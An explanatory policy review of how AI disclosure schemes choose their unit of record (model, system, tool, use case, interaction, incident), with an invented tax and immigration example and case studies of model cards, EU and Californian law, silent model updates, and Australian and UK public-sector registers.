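# The unit of disclosure for AI deployment: what reporting by model, tool, use, conversation or output lets overseers see

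## What a unit of disclosure is and what overseers need from it

Many rules now make companies and public bodies publish facts about the artificial intelligence (AI) they build or use. A developer may publish a model card, a short document about one trained model. A government may keep a register of the AI in its offices. The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. A scheme's unit of disclosure is whatever one record describes. It could be a model, a product, a task, a conversation, a decision about one person, or an accident. Someone has to settle on the unit before anyone can fill in a record.

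The phrase "unit of disclosure" comes from work on government registers. In *Beyond the "Black Box"*, Murad (2021) argued that the unit should be the whole decision-making system, not the algorithm in a narrow technical sense. In *Algorithm Registers*, a study of Dutch practice, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) called the unit "inherently a political choice". Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) quote this remark in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, their review of the field. An agency's choice of unit partly determines what stays hidden.

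Schemes with similar names often use different units. For *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Some rows described systems, some use cases and some applications, so they did not treat the number of rows as a measure of how much AI a government uses. For the United Kingdom, the national register held 133 records and a European collection held 135, but they could confirm only six matches between the two. Differences in naming and units may have hidden other matches.

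### Providers, deployers and one model in two offices

Responsibility for an AI system usually falls on at least two bodies. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. One body can be both, as when a ministry builds a system for its own staff. A company between the two may build another firm's model into a product, which makes it a "downstream provider".

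An invented example helps to distinguish the units. A company trains a large language model, a program that produces text, and sells access to it. A tax office uses the model to draft letters to taxpayers. An immigration office uses the same model to rank residence applications, and its officers open the top files first. Some tax letters give the wrong payment deadline. The ranking wrongly moves applications with translated documents down the list, so those applicants wait longer.

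No one in this story has all the facts. The company knows its training data and test results but may know nothing about tax deadlines or residence files, while the offices know their letters and files but little about the model. *Information Flow* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes the same gap in both directions. An employer may not know whether a hiring system's training data resemble its own applicants, and the developer of an image generator may never hear what people later did with it.

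### The units, from organisation to incident

The widest unit is the *organisation*. A record at this level describes how a body governs its AI, including which official is responsible for it, what staff may do with it, and the broad areas in which they use it. The immigration office might write that it uses AI "to support case processing", which is true but reveals neither fault. A law can place duties on a company and still require records about each model, so choosing to regulate organisations doesn't settle the unit of disclosure. This applies to the serious case that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for laws on the most advanced AI to cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. For public agencies, *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) concluded that openness about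 the organisation cannot replace checks on particular systems.

A *model* is the trained program itself, which many products and organisations may share. Its record would cover the developer, the training data, test results, known weaknesses and permitted uses. Both offices would cite the same record. It might include a useful warning that the model handles translated text badly, but it could not show that an office had started using the model to rank people's applications.

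A *system* is the model together with its instructions, filters and data. The tax office's trouble may lie in the data. If the model accurately copies deadlines from an outdated table, it would pass every test of the model and the letters would still be wrong. The immigration office may have told the model to put "complete" files first, and the model may treat a translated certificate as a missing one. A system record could include that instruction, but without results from real files, a reader would have to guess its effect.

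Many public registers list AI by *tool*, meaning a named system or project that an organisation runs, with an owner and a purpose. Suppose staff at the immigration office use a tool called CaseAssist to summarise, translate and rank files. An entry that reads "CaseAssist helps staff to process applications" gives a journalist the tool's name and an office to contact. But "process" is so vague that readers may not realise the tool also ranks files, which is the use most likely to harm applicants.

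A *use case* is one specific task, so CaseAssist would now need three entries, one of which would have to mention ranking. The nearest term in the EU AI Act is "intended purpose", which means the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Staff may use the tool differently. A use-case record also leaves out how many files the office ranked and who ended up at the bottom. And if ten agencies list ten tasks without naming the model they share, a flaw in that model looks like ten unrelated problems.

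An *interaction* is one exchange or conversation between a person and an AI system. The record for a tax letter would include the clerk's request, the draft and perhaps the clerk's corrections. It could show that the wrong date was already in the draft and that the clerk did not correct it, but not whether the letter was sent or the taxpayer relied on it. The record would also contain the taxpayer's private information, which makes it hard to publish.

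An *output* is anything a system produces, such as the letter or a file's place in the queue. People often confuse outputs with decisions. A *decision record* is an entry about one decision on one person, account or item that gives the outcome, the date, the reason and perhaps whether AI played a part. For the tax office, a copy of each letter would be enough to find the wrong dates. The immigration office's problem is harder to find because its applicants suffer from delay, and an applicant who is still waiting has no decision to record. Even with a log of every ranking, someone reading one entry at a time would notice nothing odd.

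The last unit is the *incident*, an event in which AI did harm or nearly did. An incident record can be the most detailed of all, with a date, a victim and a cause, but somebody has to notice the incident first. A taxpayer who gets a penalty will complain, but an applicant has no way to know that their file sits low in a queue. Reporting also depends on how serious the harm must be. A "serious incident" in the EU AI Act means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One wrong deadline probably falls below that threshold, though unequal treatment of applicants might meet it if discovered.

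### Three audiences for a record

An organization can disclose to everyone, to regulators only, or to the person affected. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on data protection and AI law, describes how EU law does all three. The public has access to a database of high-risk systems. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can demand documents, data sets and in certain cases source code. When a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, that person can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

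These rights leave gaps in the invented case. Drafting letters would probably not count as high-risk, so the tax office might have nothing to register. The immigration ranking might well count, but the Act puts migration and law enforcement systems in a non-public section of the database, as Peljto and colleagues note. The applicant's right to an explanation covers decisions, and it's unclear whether a place in a queue counts as a decision.

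Keeping some records closed can stop people from evading a fraud detector or competitors from copying a pricing model. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reply that decision-makers also use these arguments to cover self-serving behaviour. They would base the duty to disclose on the pattern of an algorithm's errors and the accuracy of its proxies, the measurable stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about. The immigration office would have a weak claim to secrecy on that test, because it uses "complete file" as a proxy for "ready to decide" and the errors fall on people with translated papers. A scheme can also show different parts of a record to different audiences. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes that only auditors and agencies might see demographic data, while lists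 of uses carry little risk for consumers.

Current practice seems to serve some audiences better than others. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. Only 28% of the users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy group. The policy group was small and came largely through the researchers' own contacts. The users' answers also may not reflect the needs of someone like a residence applicant, who doesn't use the ranking system and may not know it exists.

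### Four questions to put to a record

Overseers need a record in which the harm can appear. They also need either a denominator, meaning the total number of uses, people or decisions to set the harm against, or a group to compare with. Whoever reads the record must be able to trace it to a responsible body and act on it.

Whether a harm can appear in the records depends on the unit, as the two offices show, and on which deployments are recorded at all. Peljto and colleagues cite criticism that the early registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Changing the fields in each entry would not have added the missing deployments.

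Overseers need denominators to turn counts into rates. Forty complaints about wrong deadlines are a rate of 10% if the tax office sent 400 letters, but 0.01% if it sent 400,000. For the ranking, they also need a total for each group of files. Suppose the office ranks 1,000 files, of which 200 contain translated documents. If the bottom half includes 120 of those 200 files and 380 of the other 800, the rates are 60% and 47.5%. Nobody can calculate that difference unless the records note which files had translations, and an office that never thought about translation would not have noted it. An auditor can use a gap like this to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove unfair treatment, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

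Every register that Das and Guha compared names a responsible organisation, but tracing a fault in a tool that uses a shared model also requires the model's supplier and version. The tax office is responsible for the stale table of deadlines, for example, while the provider may be responsible for a weakness with translated text. Documents that describe an older version can also mislead overseers. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a hospital that changes the model in a diagnosis tool without updating its documents, so the regulator orders safeguards for a model no longer in use.

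The registers do badly on the last question. Only one register in the comparison, the US inventory, had a field for how to appeal. Two had a field for risks, and two had a field for outside evaluation.

### What readers do with a record, and why publication is not enough

Auditors, journalists and regulators want different things from the same entry. An auditor tests what an organisation has written against what it does. For example, the prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) grades organisations on whether they have identified appropriate and inappropriate uses, and whether they share methods, data sets, code and impact measurements as far as is appropriate. An auditor can start from a public entry but then needs access to the system.

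Journalists mostly use a record as a lead. The name of a tool and its owner is enough to file a freedom of information request or call a former employee, and the story then depends on finding people the tool harmed. Often, though, the harm comes to light first. Murad observed that facts about public-sector algorithms tend to come out after someone, frequently a public interest group, has exposed a harm.

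Regulators use disclosures to monitor organisations and as evidence in investigations, as *Disclosure by Design* (Norval, Cornelius and colleagues, 2022) explains, and they can follow up with guidance, warnings or penalties. NTIA distinguishes information that companies "push" out from information that others "pull" from a system. Regulators can pull information because they can compel organisations to disclose it, but most members of the public have to rely on what organisations push out.

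Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, define transparency as a relation between a system and a person, not a property of the system. A system is transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can settle that person's legitimate questions. Their case is a recruitment tool in a municipality. A candidate asks why the employer turned them down, a recruiter asks how the scores came about, and an auditor asks whether all candidates get equal treatment. A fairness score for the model answers none of these questions, because the decision also depends on what the recruiters do. Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the person can understand the answer.

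Many disclosures fail because their readers can't understand them. Norval and colleagues found that organisations often hand over technical "data dumps" that only experts can read. They argue that information should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the kind of accountability at stake. Participants in their user study found a redesigned disclosure easier to use and felt more confident that they understood it, though this confidence does not show that they could catch an organisation in a breach.

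Even a clear record helps only if someone has the power to respond to it. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* describes a plan to make American hospitals publish errors that killed or seriously injured patients. The plan was meant to let patients choose safer hospitals, which would give managers a reason to cut errors. Six years after the proposal, nearly all of that information was still in hospital files, if anyone had collected it. The plan also relied on choice, which people dealing with the two offices don't have. A taxpayer, for example, can't switch to another tax authority. Pressure on the offices has to come from a court, a regulator, a legislature or the press.

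*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits to the idea that seeing a system lets people govern it. For example, exposure changes little when those responsible can ignore it without consequences. Important information can be buried in a large volume of material, sometimes deliberately, and a system may change after its description is published. The paper recommends examining the whole system of people, rules, data and code rather than a single component. This is a reason not to rely on model records alone, though the argument is conceptual and the paper doesn't test any particular disclosure scheme.

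Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Dutch evidence is consistent with this. Nieuwenhuizen interviewed 27 people who run or use algorithm registers, and the watchdogs and oversight authorities among them did not find the registers useful. The interviews also suggested that registers may have a benefit inside the agencies, because officials who must write down an algorithm's purpose and the legal basis for using it have to think about whether they can justify it. This could improve conduct even if no outsider reads the register, but an outsider could not confirm the improvement from the register.

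## Frontier model documentation: one record per model

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many other organisations adapt to their own tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. Only a few companies build them, and most of what outsiders can read about them comes from documents that each describe a single model. Developers first wrote these documents voluntarily, but European and Californian law now requires some developers to produce them.

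### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that every trained model come with a short document, called a model card, covering its intended uses, its data, its test results and the cases where people shouldn't use it. Developers would report test results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a group for which the model works badly. One of the paper's two sample cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs, which wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other people. The other card compared two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity, and the older version did badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

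A smile detector does one task, so its developer can test it on the kind of images it will process in use. Such testing is much harder for a language model, which has thousands of possible uses. What people get from a chatbot also depends on the filters and instructions around the model. Companies therefore began to publish system cards, which cover those parts as well as the model. Meta released one in 2022 for the system that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 (2023) covered the usage rules and monitoring around the model as well as its training. The name "system card" can mislead, because a developer's card covers the system that the developer built, and a ministry that puts its own instructions and data around the same model has a different system.

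Most developers write far less. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. An overseer would badly need the last two. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and downloads of those models rose somewhat afterwards. Cards may therefore help people choose a model, which is a different purpose from finding harm. The study describes an earlier period, and most of the cards were unrelated to frontier companies.

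In the same year, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers publish regular reports on their models, as social media companies had reported since 2010 on government requests to remove content. Those companies had decided for themselves what to count and how, which made their reports hard to compare. Bommasani and colleagues wanted outsiders to set the list of questions. They took 100 questions from an index they had launched in 2023.

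### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of that index, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Newer models have since replaced most of those flagships.

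The fall in the average score probably overstates how much information companies have withdrawn. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The average rose by 9.71 points after companies discussed their first scores with the team, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company puts into answering. Still, some information did disappear. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, a withdrawal that anyone can detect by comparing the two years' records.

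All 13 companies list permitted and prohibited uses, and 12 publish tests of what their model can do. But only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence that their safeguards work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that results on standard tests of responsible AI are rare for frontier models. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies have a commercial reason to disclose more about capabilities than risks, because good test results help to sell a model and an admitted risk could help someone who sues.

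Companies also publish little about what happens after release. On average they met 25% of the criteria on usage data and 29% of those on impact. None gave detailed usage figures for its flagship model, so an auditor can't calculate from these disclosures how often a harm occurs across many deployers. The differences between companies suggest that they have a good deal of choice about what to disclose. IBM met every criterion on training data, computing power and other inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral met none.

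### What the law requires for each model

The EU AI Act provides for different versions of the record for different readers. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models (roughly, foundation models) to keep technical documentation up to date and to give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its architecture and size, how it was trained and tested, where the data came from, and the computing power and energy used in training. Annex XII is a shorter list of what providers must give companies that want to build the model into their own products and need to know its abilities and limits. The public receives only a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free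 and open-source licence are exempt from the duties to document it for authorities and for these companies, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of such models must also evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Annex XI requires details of the evaluations. All these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines.

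Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025. Its Model Documentation Form combines the contents of both annexes and marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk also send the AI Office a report on those risks. They must publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so a journalist may see much less than a regulator. Neither annex requires a list of the organisations that use the model.

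Even the public summary of training data may not do what its supporters hope. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares what such summaries contain with what different readers would need. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on a particular book would need a way to look up that book, which a summary by type of source can't provide. Outsiders also can't easily check a summary against the finished model, because a model may have learned from a text without ever repeating it. Shen and colleagues see the same problem in California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their data.

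SB 53, California's main law on frontier models, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than wrong dates in tax letters would cause.

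New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The state then amended it to follow California's more closely, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents.

### Silent updates

These records are useful only if they describe the model people are using. A provider can change what users get without renaming the model, announcing the change or repeating the safety tests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders could detect such a change.

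They distinguish three layers at which a change can happen. In the model layer, the provider retrains the model or compresses it to make it cheaper to run. The system layer includes the provider's standing instructions to the model, the filters that block some requests, the documents and tools the model can use, and the routing that sends a question to one model or another. At the surface layer, one product name may refer to different things in a chatbot and in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. Current rules mostly cover the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer.

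Abraham and Bucknall checked whether each provider's latest safety document named the exact version tested, whether customers could still call up that version, and whether the document explained the methods well enough for someone else to repeat the tests. They did not count a family name such as "GPT-5" as a version, because a provider can use the same name for a new model. They also tried to trace an API answer back to the evaluation of the version that produced it.

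The study covered nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock, that run other companies' models. The nine companies scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 on questions about topics such as version names, change logs and safety tests. OpenAI scored the most points, 23. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. Meta scored lowest, with 8, but its API was behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check.

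| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Use dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Publish safety test figures | 7 |
| Compare safety between versions | 6 |
| Document a name that always refers to the same version | 5 |
| List the version behind each changeable name | 2 |
| Name the exact version tested | 1 (in part) |
| Let outsiders match the served model to its safety tests | 0 |
| Tie the usage policy to a version | 0 |

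Most of these companies publish a good deal of safety testing. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic was the only company to identify the version it tested, although some of its figures on dangerous capabilities come from other internal versions, including ones without safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but customers can use dated versions, such as one from 7 August 2025. An auditor can't tell from the card which dated version produced the results.

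An API may return a version name, but an outsider has to take the provider's word that the name is right. The zero for matching served models to their tests doesn't show that any provider swapped a model, and Abraham and Bucknall didn't measure how often silent updates happen. One author did all the scoring, and the other checked the evidence behind each score without rescoring the companies. They used only public documents and ordinary API access, so a provider may well have internal records that link every test to a version. A regulator, unlike a journalist, might be able to demand those records.

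Some changes behind a fixed model name are public. DeepSeek's release notes show that "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months. Where a provider keeps no such notes, outsiders have to run their own tests. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2024), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%.

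Terms of service can hinder such tests. Abraham and Bucknall classify six of the nine companies as restricting them, but only Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. The other five companies forbid customers to use the service for competing products, which may or may not apply to an academic auditor. Anthropic enforced such a clause in July 2025 when it cut off OpenAI's access, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

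The same model can behave differently depending on which host runs it. Microsoft's Azure applies its own content filters to OpenAI's models by default. Numerical precision can also affect a model's answers, and Together AI was the only host to publish the precision at which it runs each model. Amazon's Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service. On the four questions for hosts, six of the seven hosts scored three and Fireworks AI scored two. Replicate had the best practice, giving each version an identifier computed from its contents so that an evaluator can return to the version they tested. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run that version, but the example suggests that other companies could offer fixed versions if they wanted to.

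Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for new disclosure. A large change in what the model can do or refuses to do would require a new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. The provider would also have to log, within a fixed time, any change to components such as filters, routing or standing instructions. With such a log, the record would describe successive versions of a system rather than just a model. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and a provider could tune its system to the chosen tests while its behaviour changed in other ways.

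### Model registries and their critics

The model is still the best unit of disclosure for some problems. A few developers supply thousands of deployers, so a regulator can follow the developers with a fairly small staff. Every office that uses a model is exposed to its faults, and all of them could learn of a fault from one note in the model record. Some dangers also exist before anyone puts the model to a particular use. Whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon depends largely on its training and safeguards, which its developer can test far better than a deployer such as a tax office can.

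*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep registers of frontier models. Before releasing a model, its developer would register it and report its size, training data, computing power, test results, security measures and monitoring methods. The developer would not need a licence or have to meet a quality standard. Companies that use frontier models would have to check that the developer had registered them, and a developer that failed to comply would be fined a percentage of its turnover. Other industries already have registration rules. Chemical suppliers in the EU, for example, must register any substance they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year.

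McKernon and colleagues' proposal would keep the burden on developers low but make the record less complete. Developers could group models into families, maintain details only for the most capable members and review their entries twice a year. DeepSeek replaced the model behind one name about every two months, so a family entry reviewed that rarely could have missed most of the changes. The proposal also favours confidentiality where practical, which would make the register more useful to regulators than to the press.

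In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues see one clear benefit in registration. A register gives each model an identity, which helps a regulator tell whether several reports of accidents with AI products concern the same model. But they doubt that regulators could decide which models to register. Researchers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and a model that falls below a threshold at release may cross it later, when users train it further, find better prompts or connect it to other software. Computing power is easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get similar abilities from smaller models.

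A broad register could also overwhelm its staff. Hugging Face alone had more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote, and regulators with too many entries would overlook both errors and the models that matter most. They would also need time and legal powers to check what developers tell them, and they may not use those powers. American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to post results in a federal database, yet almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone. Companies may also try to stay below a threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell under the limit. An AI developer could similarly make a model do badly on the test that decides whether it must register.

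How much these objections matter depends on the scheme. SB 53 and Article 55 set computing thresholds so high that few models qualify, which largely resolves the objection about volume. But a small model with dangerous abilities may never get such a record. Guha and colleagues also warn that paperwork for each release can delay updates that fix faults. This is a problem for the triggers Abraham and Bucknall propose, because a provider that must repeat its evaluation after a large change in refusals may be slower to repair a bad filter.

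### Harm in one deployer's use

A developer writes most of the model record before release, when few of the model's uses exist. Guha and colleagues question whether developers can foresee a project's effects at that stage. In the invented example, the tax office supplied the outdated table of deadlines and the immigration office supplied the ranking instruction, so a regulator would find neither in the full Annex XI documentation, even with every test result included.

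Developers often can't fill this gap later, because they don't know what their customers do with the models. IBM and Writer, two of the three highest scorers in the index, disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how, and how much, people use their models. One question in the index covers the five largest government contracts for a model. A journalist might learn from the answer that an immigration office had bought access, but not that its staff use the model to rank people. Some developers publish studies of what people ask their models to do, but these describe broad patterns across many users.

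The breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted has a similar limit. A developer could test its model on translated documents and publish a separate score for them. But the gap between translated and other files in the immigration office's queue depends on the office's own instruction and mix of files, and only the office has the data to calculate it.

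## One statement per agency or one record per tool: Australia and the United Kingdom

Only the office that uses a model knows what it uses the model for, so some governments make their own agencies disclose this. Australia requires one statement from each federal agency covering all its AI, while the United Kingdom requires one record for each tool that affects the public. The difference matters a great deal in welfare departments, where software may help decide whose claim an official checks for fraud.

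### Australia's agency statements

The Australian government issued its policy on AI use in August 2024 and revised it in December 2025. Most federal agencies must publish an AI transparency statement on their own websites, though defence bodies and intelligence agencies are exempt. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, researchers searched for these statements in November 2025, using each site's search function or checking its policy pages by hand. They counted only pages with a title such as "AI Transparency Statement". They found 101 statements and recorded 72 agencies as having none, although a few of these may have published the information under another title.

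The ADM+S Centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* also reports that its researchers failed to find many of the required statements despite considerable effort. Agencies that don't publish a statement face no penalty, and no public central list shows which agencies have complied. When an agency has no statement, the public can't tell whether it uses no AI or has ignored the rule.

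The 101-statement study sorted all 2,923 sentences in the statements by subject. Every agency mentioned its compliance with regulations, on average in about eight passages. About 92% mentioned how they monitor AI, but only 74% included anything about its effects on the public. The count was lenient, because a single relevant sentence was enough. The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, but a readability formula rated the typical one at college level.

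Only 41% of the agencies explained what they meant by AI, and the definition can affect what a statement leaves out. The Australian Taxation Office writes that "we don't consider rules-based analytics" to be AI, because such software doesn't infer how to produce its outputs. The researchers point out that an expert may write the rules, or an agency may extract them from a model trained on past cases and then fix them in place. Extracted rules can keep the model's faults but still fall outside the definition.

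Older and simpler software can do great harm too. *Designing transparency for government AI* cites the Robodebt scandal as one reason for such disclosure schemes. Robodebt produced false debts for Australians on benefits by averaging their annual earnings to estimate their fortnightly income. An agency that followed the tax office's definition could leave a similar system out of its statement.

Agencies that deal with vulnerable people tend to describe what they don't do with AI. Services Australia, which pays benefits, states that it does not use AI to process claims and that people make the final decisions. This statement has some value because a journalist who found AI in the claims process could hold the agency to it. But agencies generally state that a person is involved without explaining how that person reviews the AI's output or how often they overrule it.

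Disclosure by agency also splits up the facts about shared technology. The Senate, the House of Representatives and the Parliamentary Budget Office all rely on the Department of Parliamentary Services for their computing, so a reader must combine several statements to learn what one of them uses and who controls it. Many agencies name Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, as a main use of AI. Readers learn little about risk from the name, since staff could use Copilot to tidy an email or to summarise a sensitive brief for a minister.

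### The British record for each tool

The UK launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. The government announced in February 2024 that it would make the standard mandatory. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, published that December, sets out who and what the requirement covers. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for all government departments, and for arm's-length bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers) that deliver frontline services or deal directly with the public. It is only recommended for councils and police forces.

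A tool needs a record if it has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or interacts directly with the public. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* defines algorithmic tools to include statistical models and other complex algorithms as well as AI. The *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* illustrates the first criterion with a score that helps a department determine who is eligible for benefits, and the second with a chatbot on a council's website.

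This test keeps most ordinary office software off the register, but it leaves departments to judge what counts as significant influence. The immigration office in the invented example could argue that its ranking only affects the order in which officers open files. That argument would be weak, since the order determines how long people wait. But outsiders can't challenge the office's judgement unless they know the tool exists.

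The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers. Tier 1 is a short summary for general readers, with the tool's name, a description and a contact address. Tier 2, for specialists, covers the tool's owner and suppliers, the reasons for using it, its place in the wider process, how often staff use it, how people review its output and how someone can appeal. It also covers the names and versions of the models inside the tool, other details about those models, the data, the risks and any impact assessments. The unit of disclosure is the tool, but a complete record would also contain much of what a model card has and a good deal about how the tool is used. Departments can publish a record but withhold individual fields on grounds taken from the Freedom of Information Act.

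The register had just over 70 records in May 2025. It had 125 by the time of *Designing transparency for government AI* in 2026, and Das and Guha counted 133 when they gathered their data that summer. The register's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lists 37 organisations, only nine of them local councils. The page also has categories for tools in development and retired tools, so the number of records is not the number of tools in use.

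The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the scheme, reports in *Working in the open* that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every in-scope tool identified by March 2025. The target left out arm's-length bodies and any tool that departments identified after March 2025, so the records do not give "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms, as GDS claims. Departments also searched their own offices, so a tool that nobody recognised as in scope would not have counted against the target.

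GDS also reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding of government algorithms and trust in them. It describes this work as an analysis of the published records that gave it "insights" for future policy, but it reports no findings, and none appear to be public. Analysing the records can show whether they are clear and complete, but to find out whether they affect trust, GDS would have to survey people who had read them and people who had not, and compare their answers.

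*Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study of public attitudes that informed the standard, concluded that publishing this information could slightly increase understanding and trust, but that very few people engage with the subject. Participants wanted everything available on request, and expected journalists and researchers to read it for them and raise any concerns. A fair test of the register is therefore whether these readers can use it to find harms.

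### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't manage until their first payment can ask for an advance, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to estimate how likely each request is to be fraudulent. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or refuses them. To limit bias, DWP mixes in other requests and doesn't tell the employee which ones the model referred or their scores.

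Outsiders learned about the model without the register. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had made many freedom of information requests about DWP's automated systems, but DWP had refused to give details. DWP's accounts and a National Audit Office report confirmed the model's existence in July 2022, as the charity recounts in *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. In February 2024 DWP carried out an internal "fairness analysis" of the model. The Public Law Project obtained the 11-page document through another request, and the press reported on it late that year.

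The analysis found statistically significant differences between groups, both in how often the model referred their requests and in what happened afterwards. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, this was true of every characteristic DWP analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP did not analyse race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. The department concluded that it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment, mainly because a person makes every decision.

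DWP redacted the details that would have let readers check this conclusion, including which age groups the model was more likely to pick out wrongly, how it treated different nationalities, and whether disabled people were more or less likely than others to face an unnecessary check. Officials said they had removed the information to stop people from gaming the system.

At that time the register had no entry for the model. The minister Andrew Western was asked in Parliament when DWP would publish one. He answered on 1 April 2025 that the department was still working to finalise its records, according to Parallel Parliament's page of parliamentary answers, *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025). The entry appeared on 16 December 2025, about a year after the press coverage and more than three years after the accounts had confirmed that the model existed.

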